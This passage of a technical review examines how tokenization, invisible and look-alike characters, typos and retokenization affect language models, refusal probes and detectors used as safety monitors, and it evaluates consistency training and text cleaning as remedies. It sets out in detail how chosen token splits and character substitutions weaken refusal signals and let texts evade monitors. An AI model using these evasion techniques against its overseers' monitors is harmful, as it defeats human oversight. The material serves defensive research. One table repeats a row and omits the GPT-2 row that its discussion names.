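For invisible characters, the language mattered more than the tokenizer. The mean drop was 0.24 in Persian and −0.01 in Chinese, so an auditor who tested only Chinese would have concluded that invisible characters are harmless. Altıntaş and colleagues think a misplaced invisible character in Persian probably disrupts both the joining of letters and the boundaries between words.

mBERT, whose tokenizer converts or deletes invisible characters, had the smallest drop in Persian, 0.09, and none in Chinese, as one would expect if the characters never reached the model. XGLM's tokenizer handles them similarly, but XGLM's drop in Persian was 0.19, possibly because a tokenizer can turn an invisible character into an ordinary space, which still splits the word in two. An auditor comparing tokenizers therefore needs to check their output and not rely on an entry such as "normalizes invisible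 characters".

Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate ordinary typing errors with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı", meaning "number of days". If the space comes one letter too late, the phrase becomes "güns ayısı". The last column of the table gives each model's drop on the full set of Turkish typos.

| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı | Drop, Turkish typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | gün, sayısı | gün, ##s, ay, ##ısı | 0.23 |
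| Llama 3.2 | gün, sayısı | gü, ns, ay, ısı | 0.22 |
| Comma | g, ün, say, ı, s, ı | g, ü, ns, ay, ı, s, ı | 0.04 |
| Comma | g, ün, say, ı, s, ı | g, ü, ns, ay, ı, s, ı | 0.04 |
| ByT5 | single bytes | the same bytes, two of them swapped | 0.11 |

With mBERT's and Llama 3.2's tokenizers, the misplaced space destroys the token for "sayısı" and leaves fragments with little meaning. With ByT5, two neighboring bytes change places and everything else stays the same. The researchers conclude that tokenizers with large pieces are more fragile, because one wrong character can break up a familiar word. The table supports this only in part. GPT-2's and Comma's tokenizers split the altered phrase in exactly the same way, but their models' drops are 0.22 and 0.04. (What happens inside a model when familiar words arrive in unfamiliar pieces needs separate evidence.)

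### How much is due to size and training

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version in three sizes. The average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion. Accuracy on the plain questions improved much more, from 78% to 87% to 93%. The largest model lost less accuracy to typos and similar noise, but its drop on styled characters was still 0.60. Using a bigger monitor with the same tokenizer is therefore unlikely to solve the problem with styled text.

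The researchers conclude from this and other tests that tokenizer design is the dominant factor. Their own results for released models cast doubt on this as a general rule. Qwen3-8B-Base, which was trained on far more text, has the same tokenizer as the Qwen 3 model in the experiment and nearly the same accuracy on plain questions (87% and 88%). But its average drop is 0.11 instead of 0.26, and its drop on styled characters is 0.30 instead of 0.57. The two models' average drops differ by 0.15, more than the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers.

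The researchers note that the comparison isn't controlled, because released models differ in data, size and training methods. Not all of them improved as much. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has an average drop of 0.21, against 0.26 for its counterpart in the experiment, and both drop by 0.59 on styled characters. Still, the Qwen result shows that a tokenizer alone doesn't determine how a model reacts.

The fourteen models also trained on different amounts of text, because some tokenizers pack more text into each token. 100 billion tokens came to 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text. The drops were 0.23 for Llama 3.2, 0.24 for Gemma 2 and Comma, and 0.25 for Qwen 3. Comma's 0.04 lead over the other three in the main experiment disappeared. The researchers read the rerun as confirming their results. It does confirm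 the overall level of the drops, but it also suggests that the differences between ordinary BPE tokenizers are too small to rank them.

The tokenizers differ in vocabulary, splitting method, normalization, pre-tokenization and the text used to build the vocabulary. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences, and the feature responsible is fairly clear only for styled characters. Varying one feature at a time would require purpose-built tokenizers.

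Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from monitoring. The fourteen models are base models, which only continue text and were not trained to recognize danger or follow instructions. An average drop doesn't show which questions a model got wrong. Two models with a drop of 0.25 may fail on the same questions or on different ones, and a second monitor is useful only to the extent that its failures differ from the first's.

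### Altering the harmless texts too

The detectors in Shill and Nandi's study are closer to monitors. They estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, not whether the text is dangerous, but like monitors, they produce a score and flag texts above a threshold. Two of the nine are trained classifiers. The other seven compute a statistic from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the text's tokens, so a tester can change the model without changing the formula, and vice versa.

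Shill and Nandi used 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, a public collection, each in its original form and with eleven kinds of alteration. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, and the other half to check the threshold. They then repeated the study with the same number of documents from another collection, DetectRL.

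Most earlier studies altered only the machine-written texts. Let S stand for the detector's score, H for the human texts and M for the machine-written ones, and let a small a mark the altered versions. The usual one-sided measure and Shill and Nandi's two-sided measure are then:

one-sided = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

For example, suppose two human texts score 0.2 and 0.4 and two machine-written texts score 0.3 and 0.6. The machine-written text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Suppose an alteration then adds 0.35 to the score of any text. The altered machine-written texts score 0.65 and 0.95, above both unaltered human texts, so the one-sided AUROC rises to 1. If the human texts are altered too, they score 0.55 and 0.75, and the two-sided AUROC is still 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only one of the unaltered texts,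 which is machine-written, but flags all four altered texts.

The detector based on log-likelihood, the average log-probability of a text's tokens, behaved similarly. Its AUROC on unaltered documents was 0.752. With invisible characters added, the one-sided AUROC rose to 0.996, but the two-sided AUROC was 0.576, not far above guessing. The detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents. Across both collections, the one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, but none of these gains remained statistically significant in the two-sided test.

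For monitors, the equivalent of a human document is an ordinary, harmless message. These messages can also contain invisible characters, which people unknowingly copy from web pages and PDFs. If a test alters only the dangerous messages, a monitor that flags anything unusual can appear to be detecting tampering.

### One tokenizer, opposite reactions

The same alterations affected the detectors very differently. The table shows the share of altered human documents from RAID that each detector flagged, at the threshold that flags 1% of unaltered ones.

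| Formula | Language model behind it | Invisible characters | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0% | 70% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0% | 13% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 2% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | two Falcon models (7 billion each) | 99.9% | 23% |
| Lastde | GPT-Neo | 10% | 71% |
| Log-rank | GPT-Neo | 81% | 0% |
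| Log-likelihood | GPT-Neo | 98% | 0% |

Fast-DetectGPT estimates how much less probable a text would become if a few of its words changed. When invisible characters were added to human documents, it flagged about 2% of them using GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and 99.9% using a pair of Falcon models. On DetectRL the figures were 1% and 99%. The Falcon pair was the better detector on unaltered text, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.828, so it would have come out ahead in an ordinary accuracy test.

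The tokenizers could explain this gap. Falcon's default vocabulary has 65,024 entries, according to Hugging Face, and GPT-Neo's has 50,257. But the two setups also differ in other ways. Falcon was trained on its own mixture of data, according to the model card *Falcon-7B*, while GPT-Neo was trained on a dataset called the Pile. The Falcon setup also uses two models, both larger than GPT-Neo.

Look-alike characters allow a better test because GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT Neo* loads the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo with GPT-2's tokenizer, and the default vocabulary size, 50,257, is also the same as GPT-2's. Shill and Nandi used the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo. The two models should therefore receive identical token numbers for the same document.

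GPT-2 and GPT-Neo nevertheless reacted in opposite directions. With look-alike characters in the machine-written texts, Fast-DetectGPT's one-sided AUROC rose by 0.230 with GPT-2 and fell by 0.304 with GPT-Neo. The share of machine-written documents it flagged rose from 38% to 61% with GPT-2 and fell from 69% to 8% with GPT-Neo. Something other than the tokenizer must explain the difference. Possible causes include size, training data (GPT-2 learned from a 40-gigabyte dataset, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*) and architecture (every other layer of GPT-Neo uses only the nearest 256 tokens). Size seems to matter, because switching between GPT-2 and its larger version, GPT-2 XL, reduced the share of human documents flagged from 70% to 13%.

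The opposite signs show only which way the scores moved. Both versions of the detector got worse in the two-sided test, where GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.45 and GPT-Neo's from 0.83 to 0.60. The reversal appears only in RAID. On DetectRL, the one-sided AUROC fell with both models, but its look-alike alteration also replaces words, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both collections are in English and date from 2024. Cleaning the text first removes most of these effects.

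The four GPT-Neo rows in the table are even more closely matched, since they share a tokenizer, model and token probabilities and differ only in the formula. With invisible characters added, log-likelihood flagged 98% of human documents and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2%. One likely reason is that repeated invisible characters are easy to predict, which raises the average probability of the whole text. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with slightly changed versions of itself, so this general rise may largely cancel out.

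This gap is about as large as the one between GPT-Neo and the Falcon pair. Running both formulas on a single copy of GPT-Neo, with no second tokenizer, would give conflicting results for nearly every human-written document with added invisible characters.

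## Why splitting the same words differently changes a model's behavior

Retokenization changes a text's tokens but keeps every character, so it can show whether the tokens alone affect a model. Adding look-alike or invisible characters changes both the text and its tokens, so a test that does this can't show which change affected the model.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose a vocabulary contains all single letters and the longer pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The standard tokenization is the single token "revolution", but any sequence of tokens from the vocabulary that spells the word exactly is also valid, such as re|v|ol|ution or one token per letter. The word has nine valid tokenizations: the single token, plus the eight combinations of keeping or splitting "re", "ol" and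 "ution". Ten such words in a row would have 9¹⁰ valid tokenizations, or about 3.5 billion.

The depth of a tokenization is how many more tokens it has than the standard tokenization. The depth of re|v|ol|ution is 3, because it has four tokens instead of one, and the letter-by-letter version has a depth of 9.

A monitor that receives plain text would never get re|v|ol|ution for a correctly spelled "revolution", but a typo or a stray character inside the word can produce similar fragments. Retokenizing the correctly spelled word tests how well a model handles such fragments without the change in spelling.

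### How a model puts words back together

A language model keeps one vector for each token's position and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first brings information from other positions into each vector, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each vector separately.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how these steps rebuild a word from its pieces. They split words that are single tokens for Llama 2 7B into two pieces each. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector the model computes for the whole word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

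Some cuts change the model's predictions much more than others. After ad|vanced, its predictions for the next word nearly match those for the uncut word, and include "technology". After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" started a new word. The model's top prediction matched the one for the uncut word 78% of the time among the fifth of cut words with the highest similarity to the uncut word, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth.

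To find out which step rebuilds a word from its pieces, Busigin and Pinter compared words that share a piece. The model rebuilds "poor" well from po|or (similarity 0.91) but "error" badly from err|or (0.48). In pairs like this, where only the first piece differs, copying the output of one early attention step from the successful run into the failed run closed 53% of the gap. In pairs like fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51), where only the last piece differs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore sends a signal about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece.

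When a word is split into more than two pieces, the middle pieces pass the signal along. Llama 2 7B completes most of this processing by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six, counting layers from zero. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers varied. Models that encode positions with RoPE needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Tokenizer differences didn't explain this variation, so a monitor's architecture also affects how it recovers from an unfamiliar split.

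The experiments cover only words that have their own token, because the method needs the whole-word vector for comparison. The results may not hold for rare words and names that are always split into several tokens.

### Why most unfamiliar splits do little harm

Models acquire this tolerance gradually. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 7B standard and retokenized versions of the same programming problems at several points in its training. In the early and middle layers, the difference between the model's vectors for the two versions shrank during training but never disappeared. The difference grew in the last layer, though some of that growth may be due to scale, because the vectors there are only a normalized version of those in the layer before.

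*Broken Tokens?* measured the effect on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models (trained to respond to requests). The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that were more accurate on normal input also kept more of their performance when the same words were split differently. The standard tokenization isn't always the best. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849|207|991|3. Grouping them from the right, as 8|492|079|913, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences from 36.5% to 70.2%.

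Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, also recognize retokenized words but can't respond to them properly. When a recipe request was split into single characters, one base model's answer began "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a retokenized word 91% and 92% of the time. Both performed close to chance at telling a retokenized word from a misspelled one. The researchers conclude that models treat unfamiliar splits as misspellings. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

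### What a single cut can do

These averages hide large differences between words. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, wrote twenty sentences and tried every way to cut one of their tokens into two valid ones, 526 cuts in all. For each cut, they measured how the base version of OLMo 2 7B changed its loss on a fixed continuation of the text:

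loss = −ln P(continuation | text)

The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a higher loss means the model assigns the continuation a lower probability.

The median change in loss was +0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%. The cut lowered the loss in 39.2% of cases, making the continuation more likely. The largest increase was 4.02 nats, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. It came from cutting "river" into riv|er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over".

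It is hard to predict which cuts will matter. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the change in loss from the sentence and seven features of the cut, including its place in the token and the token's length and rarity. These explained only 21% of the variation, and most of that came from knowing which sentence was cut.

They then made up to 20 random cuts in a row, 50 times for each of sixteen sentences. The loss rose in every sentence as cuts were added, but at different rates. A rise common to all the sentences accounted for 36% of the variance, differences between sentences for 43%, and the choice of cuts for 21%. In nine sentences each new cut tended to raise the loss more than the one before, and in four it tended to raise it less. The number of extra tokens in a text is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will react to it.

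Instruction tuning also changes which word splits affect a model's behavior. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 kept 30% to 44% of their base models' pattern of sensitivity after tuning, while Olmo 3 kept only about 10%. Two monitors with the same tokenizer and base model can therefore be sensitive to splits in different words.

### When the topic survives and the refusal signal weakens

A model may identify a request's topic correctly and still respond differently when the words are split differently. Wolf and colleagues studied this in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. One probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and its output indicates whether the model is about to refuse. Another sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud and malware. They trained both probes only on standard tokenizations.

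Splits chosen to weaken refusals have made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests. The table shows how often each probe was right about 63 harmful requests it had not been trained on.

| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with the same depth as the chosen splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. Random splits weakened both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The chosen splits weakened the refusal signal much more than random splits did, but weakened the topic signal no more than random ones.

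The later steps that produce a refusal still worked. When Wolf and colleagues added the missing signal back to the activations, the model refused 79% of the requests it had answered. A random signal of the same strength produced no refusals. The added signal also makes the model refuse many harmless requests, so this isn't a usable defense.

The refusal probe works like a monitor that reads a model's activations, so the result shows how such a monitor can fail along with the model. The risk exists only in systems that let users submit token numbers, because users who can only send text don't control how the tokenizer splits it.

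### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues also tested a remedy, consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as it would to the standard one. It starts with two copies of the model. The reference copy stays fixed and receives the standard tokenization, while the student copy receives a retokenized version and learns to match the reference. In one variant, the student matches the probabilities p(v) that the reference gives to each possible next token v. The penalty at each position in the answer is

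D = Σ p_reference(v) × ln( p_reference(v) / p_student(v) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the reference gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 and "snow" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23. If the two copies agreed, D would be 0. Another variant compares the two copies' internal vectors instead of their probabilities.

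This training needs no labels or model answers, because the model's own behavior on normal input is the target. For each prompt, Wolf and colleagues drew eight random tokenizations, which averaged 3.6 times the usual number of tokens. The student learned from the two with the largest penalties and from the standard tokenization.

They retokenize only the prompt, for a reason that the word "revolution" can illustrate. Suppose the model has to write this word, and the training program picks one of its nine tokenizations at random each time. Even a perfect model can't know which one is coming, so its loss can't fall below ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, even when the word itself is certain. Wolf and colleagues prove the general rule, in which H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty:

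- retokenized answer: lowest possible loss = H(text) + H(tokenization | text)
- retokenized prompt only: lowest possible loss = H(answer | prompt)

Retokenizing the training prompts doesn't change the lowest possible loss or the best possible model, because the way a prompt is split adds no information about the right answer. Retokenizing the answers as well teaches the model to write unusual tokens itself. In one such experiment, 92% of the tokens the model wrote departed from the standard tokenization, compared with less than 0.1% after training on retokenized prompts alone.

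The next table shows results for three model families. The third column gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer when a search program, run anew against each trained model, chose the splits. The last three columns give accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval), with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Knowledge | Math | Instructions |
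|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 32.0% | 57.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | match probabilities | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | match vectors | 0.5% | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 38.5% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | match probabilities | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | match vectors | 9.5% | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | none | 40.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
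| OLMo 2 7B | match probabilities | 2.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | match vectors | 4.0% | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |

The training protects all three models against chosen splits, but it seriously reduces their accuracy, especially for the two smaller ones. The "match vectors" rows show results for training that compares vectors throughout the answer. A version that takes less compute, comparing them only at the end of the prompt, lowered Gemma's math score by 54 points. Matching probabilities also raised Llama's refusal rate on safe requests that sound dangerous from 6% to 19%, while OLMo's rate hardly changed. In a monitor, the equivalent of these extra refusals would be more false alarms.

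The refusal signal also recovered after OLMo 2 learned to match probabilities. The original refusal probe was then right on about 92% of the harmful requests, even with splits chosen against the newly trained model. When the training prompts were all harmless, the probe was right only 33% of the time, about the same as before training. Harmless-only training still removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final vectors for standard and retokenized harmful requests, so making the vectors more alike was not enough to protect the signal.

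Protection against unusual splits also carried over to typos. Random spelling errors led the untrained OLMo 2 to give unsafe answers to 19.5% of harmful requests, while the models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts did so for 1% or less. But matching probabilities made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to a different attack, which adds text to the request.

Anyone adapting this training to a monitor should collect more prompts before generating more splits. After training on the full set of prompts, 2.2% of Llama 3.2 3B's sampled replies were unsafe. With an eighth of the prompts, the figure was 6.0%, and with eight times as many splits for each of those prompts, it rose to 20.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

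### Random tokenization during training

In an April 2026 study, Steger and colleagues trained models directly on randomly tokenized text, without a reference copy. They fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on spelling questions, such as which letters a word contains. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when the test questions were randomly tokenized.

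Steger and colleagues started with StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly picks a token at random and cuts it in two. It can't produce every valid tokenization. For example, it reaches re|vol|ution only if "revol" or "volution" is also a token, because its first cut has to leave two valid tokens. It also produces some splits much more often than others. They therefore developed methods that give every tokenization of a certain depth the same chance of being chosen.

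With only a few random cuts in training, StochasTok reduced the 29.8-point loss to 11.7 points, and the most even-handed of the new methods reduced it to 4.8. More cuts nearly eliminated the loss for all the methods. On the hardest test, in which a search program looked for the split most likely to produce a wrong answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while the model trained with the new method was still 69.6% accurate.

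Wolf and colleagues likewise found that mild retokenization isn't enough. Consistency training on OLMo 2 with StochasTok's shallower splits reduced unsafe answers only to 16.5%, compared with 2.0% for the deeper splits in their main experiment.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether random tokenization hurts performance. Steger and colleagues report that it preserves accuracy, but they measured this mainly on the task they trained for. Wolf and colleagues tested general skills and found losses in nearly every case, including after training with StochasTok. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, so their results don't show how the training would affect a monitor that has to explain its decision in writing.

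### Under-trained tokens

Uneven reactions can also occur when the standard tokenization contains a token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. These under-trained tokens are often called glitch tokens because they can make a model repeat a word wrongly or write about something unrelated.

Undertrained tokens arise because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A username that was common in the tokenizer's text can get its own token and then almost never appear in the model's training text. The token's vector stays close to its random starting values, so it carries little information about the name.

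Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find such tokens. In models with a separate embedding table for input, they look for unusually short vectors. In models that use the same table for input and output, they calculate the average vector u of tokens known to be unused and compare every token's vector v with it:

distance = 1 − (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

A distance near 0 means the token resembles the unused ones. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In one model, this shortcut found 175 under-trained tokens, while testing the whole vocabulary found 191.

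Typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained, but the number depends on the model as well as the tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 1.7 7B | 178 |

The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2. Both models use GPT-2's tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo did not confirm that the token is under-trained in GPT-2 itself. Two monitors that share a tokenizer can therefore have different under-trained tokens, so an auditor has to test each model separately. GPT-NeoX and Pythia have few under-trained tokens, probably because their developers built the tokenizer from the models' training data.

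*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that retokenization can repair many glitch tokens. The paper uses a much broader definition of the term, which covers any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By this definition, 12% to 20% of the tokens in each vocabulary studied were glitch tokens. Many of these are probably well trained, since models often miscount letters.

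In one example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but describes "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts. The simplest repair is to delete the merge that creates the faulty token, but this can damage other words. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer can't build the normal token "Infrastructure" without it.

GlitchPatch works without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for other ways to spell the same text with normal tokens, tests the most promising ones on the model, and saves the best one if it passes a final check. When the glitch token later appears in a prompt, the program replaces it with the saved sequence. On ten models from six tokenizer families, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal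 tokens got worse, because the program never replaces them. On tasks such as copying and answering questions, with text containing glitch tokens, accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

Some glitch tokens have no alternative spelling, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B. The saved replacements also apply to only one version of a model, so a monitor's operator would have to repeat the search after every fine-tuning. Each search takes up to about two hours on eight A100 processors. The operator should record the replacements in the audit log, because an auditor who compares a monitor's tokens with the standard tokenization may otherwise mistake a repair for tampering.

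### What steadier monitors do to disagreement

Suppose a dangerous message contains several typos. They lower the first monitor's score from 0.8 to 0.3, below its threshold of 0.5, while a second monitor still gives 0.8. An alarm that goes off when the two scores differ by more than 0.4 would catch the message. Now suppose consistency training makes the first monitor more reliable, so that the typos lower its score only to 0.75. The first monitor would then flag the message itself, but the scores would differ by only 0.05, so the alarm would not go off and the operator would lose a sign that someone may have altered the text.

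That is a good trade as long as the training works. It becomes riskier when a builder trains both monitors in the same way, because any altered text that still lowers both scores would produce neither a flag nor a gap between them. A builder could instead train only the monitor that makes the decisions, so that the two continue to react differently. None of these studies tested a pair of monitors, so a builder would need to measure the gaps on the same altered texts, both harmless and dangerous, before and after training.

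## Cleaning text before the monitors read it

Consistency training makes a monitor less sensitive to unfamiliar tokens, but it can also make it less accurate. A short program can delete or replace unusual characters before the tokenizer receives the text, which takes less work than consistency training and leaves the monitor unchanged.

If cleaning the text reverses an alteration, a second tokenizer gives no extra protection against it, so a builder should find out which alterations cleaning can reverse before paying for a second monitor.

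### The four steps

The program works in this order:

1. Remove invisible characters, except where the script needs them.
2. Use a table to replace look-alike characters with the letters they imitate.
3. Apply NFKC.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space.

Each step repairs one kind of change. Removing invisible characters rejoins the words they split, but leaves a Cyrillic "а" in place. The table replaces that letter with a Latin one. NFKC turns full-width and other styled characters into plain ones, and special spaces, such as the no-break space, into ordinary ones. This can create new double spaces, so the last step has to come after NFKC.

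Suppose someone sends the line "Add 2½ cups of water" with a full-width "A", two spaces after "Add", an invisible character inside "cups" and a Cyrillic "а" in "water". The table shows the line after each step, with a dot for each space and an underscore for the invisible character.

| Step | Text | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Ａdd··2½·cu_ps·of·wаter | 22 |
| Invisible characters removed | Ａdd··2½·cups·of·wаter | 21 |
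| Look-alikes replaced | Ａdd··2½·cups·of·water | 21 |
| NFKC applied | Add··21⁄2·cups·of·water | 23 |
| Spaces collapsed | Add·21⁄2·cups·of·water | 22 |

The program has undone all four alterations, but it has also changed a quantity in the recipe. NFKC converts "½" to "1⁄2", so "2½ cups" has become "21⁄2 cups", which reads as ten and a half cups.

The order of the middle steps depends on the table. Paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* compares NFKC with Unicode's table of look-alikes. The table maps "ſ", the long s of eighteenth-century printing, to "f" because of its shape, while NFKC maps it to "s" because of its meaning. Applying the table first turns "teſt" into "teft", while applying NFKC first turns it into "test".

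NFKC can also uncover look-alikes. For example, it turns a bold mathematical alpha into an ordinary Greek alpha, which a table that has already run will miss. But replacing a letter can leave its accent stored as a separate character, and only a later normalization will combine it with the new letter. A builder with a long table can avoid all these problems by running NFKC before and after it.

Cleaning should also come before any step that cuts the text, as the truncated café menu showed. The Unicode Consortium points out that any part of a normalized text is still normalized, but that joining two normalized texts can produce one that isn't.

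### What cleaning restores

Shill and Nandi cleaned their altered documents and scored them again with the nine detectors of AI-written text, using the thresholds they had set on unaltered text. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters to their exact original text. The other 3% differed only because NFKC changed characters that were already in the original. The log-likelihood detector flagged 98.5% of the human-written documents with invisible characters before cleaning and 1.0% after, which is the rate its threshold was meant to give.

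The next table shows each detector's detection rate after cleaning as a share of its rate on unaltered text. The ranges cover all nine detectors. The small table of characters has 47 pairs, and the full list comes from Unicode.

| Alteration | Small table | Small table, spaces collapsed | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100% | 99–100% | 100–102% |
| Look-alike characters | 86–104% | 86–103% | 80–105% |
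| Extra spaces | 0–92% | 90–100% | 92–101% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Collapsing extra spaces slightly raised one classifier's false alarms on unaltered text, although Shill and Nandi describe the step as having no drawbacks. The same classifier also benefited the most. Without this step, it detected nothing when the text contained extra spaces.

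Cleaning exactly restored only 31% of the documents with look-alikes, mainly because the small table lacks one Cyrillic capital that looks like "I". The detectors still recovered most of their detection rate, so a few leftover characters affect detection much less than the low exact-match rate suggests.

NFKC can't replace the table. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa-based classifier that also looks for AI-written text. Replacing letters with look-alikes let 41% of machine-written texts pass as human. NFKC, which protected XGLM from styled letters, left that rate unchanged, but adding a table of common look-alikes cut it to 2%. The table therefore undid nearly all the effect of the substitution, though this doesn't mean the classifier is accurate, since it also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at the same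 threshold.

The cleaning in both studies repairs only characters. Shill and Nandi's cleaning restored none of the documents in which synonyms had replaced some words, and it can't correct most typos. To handle these changes, a builder still needs monitors that are less affected by them or monitors with different weaknesses.

A different tokenizer would probably have been a poor substitute for cleaning. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) ran text containing look-alike characters through the tokenizers of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These produced 3.4, 4.0 and 4.1 times as many tokens, respectively, as they did for the plain text, and no unknown tokens. All three therefore broke familiar words into fragments, although the models may have reacted to the fragments differently.

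### Why a longer table can be worse

The standard list of look-alike characters is in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as UTS #39. The list is meant for comparing names, such as web addresses, that a person might confuse. A program computes a "skeleton" for each name. It breaks composite characters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and breaks up composites again. Two names with the same skeleton count as confusable. For example, the Latin word "scope" has the same skeleton as a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks like it.

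The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons are "not intended for display" and compares them to hash codes. They can also change between Unicode versions. Skeletons are only used to check whether two strings look alike, so misspellings in them don't matter. For example, the digit "1" becomes a lowercase "l", which turns "Route 11" into "Route ll". But a monitor has to understand the text, so these substitutions damage its input.

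Shill and Nandi tried the list as a cleaning table anyway, comparing its 1,861 entries that map to ASCII characters with their own 47 pairs. The results differed between their two collections of documents.

| Collection | Table | Substitutions reversed | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | full list | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
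| DetectRL | full list | 98.0% | 2.0% |

On DetectRL, the full list reversed 98.0% of substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the small table, but it did not restore detection. This is weak evidence against the list, because DetectRL's version of this alteration also replaces words, which no table of characters can restore.

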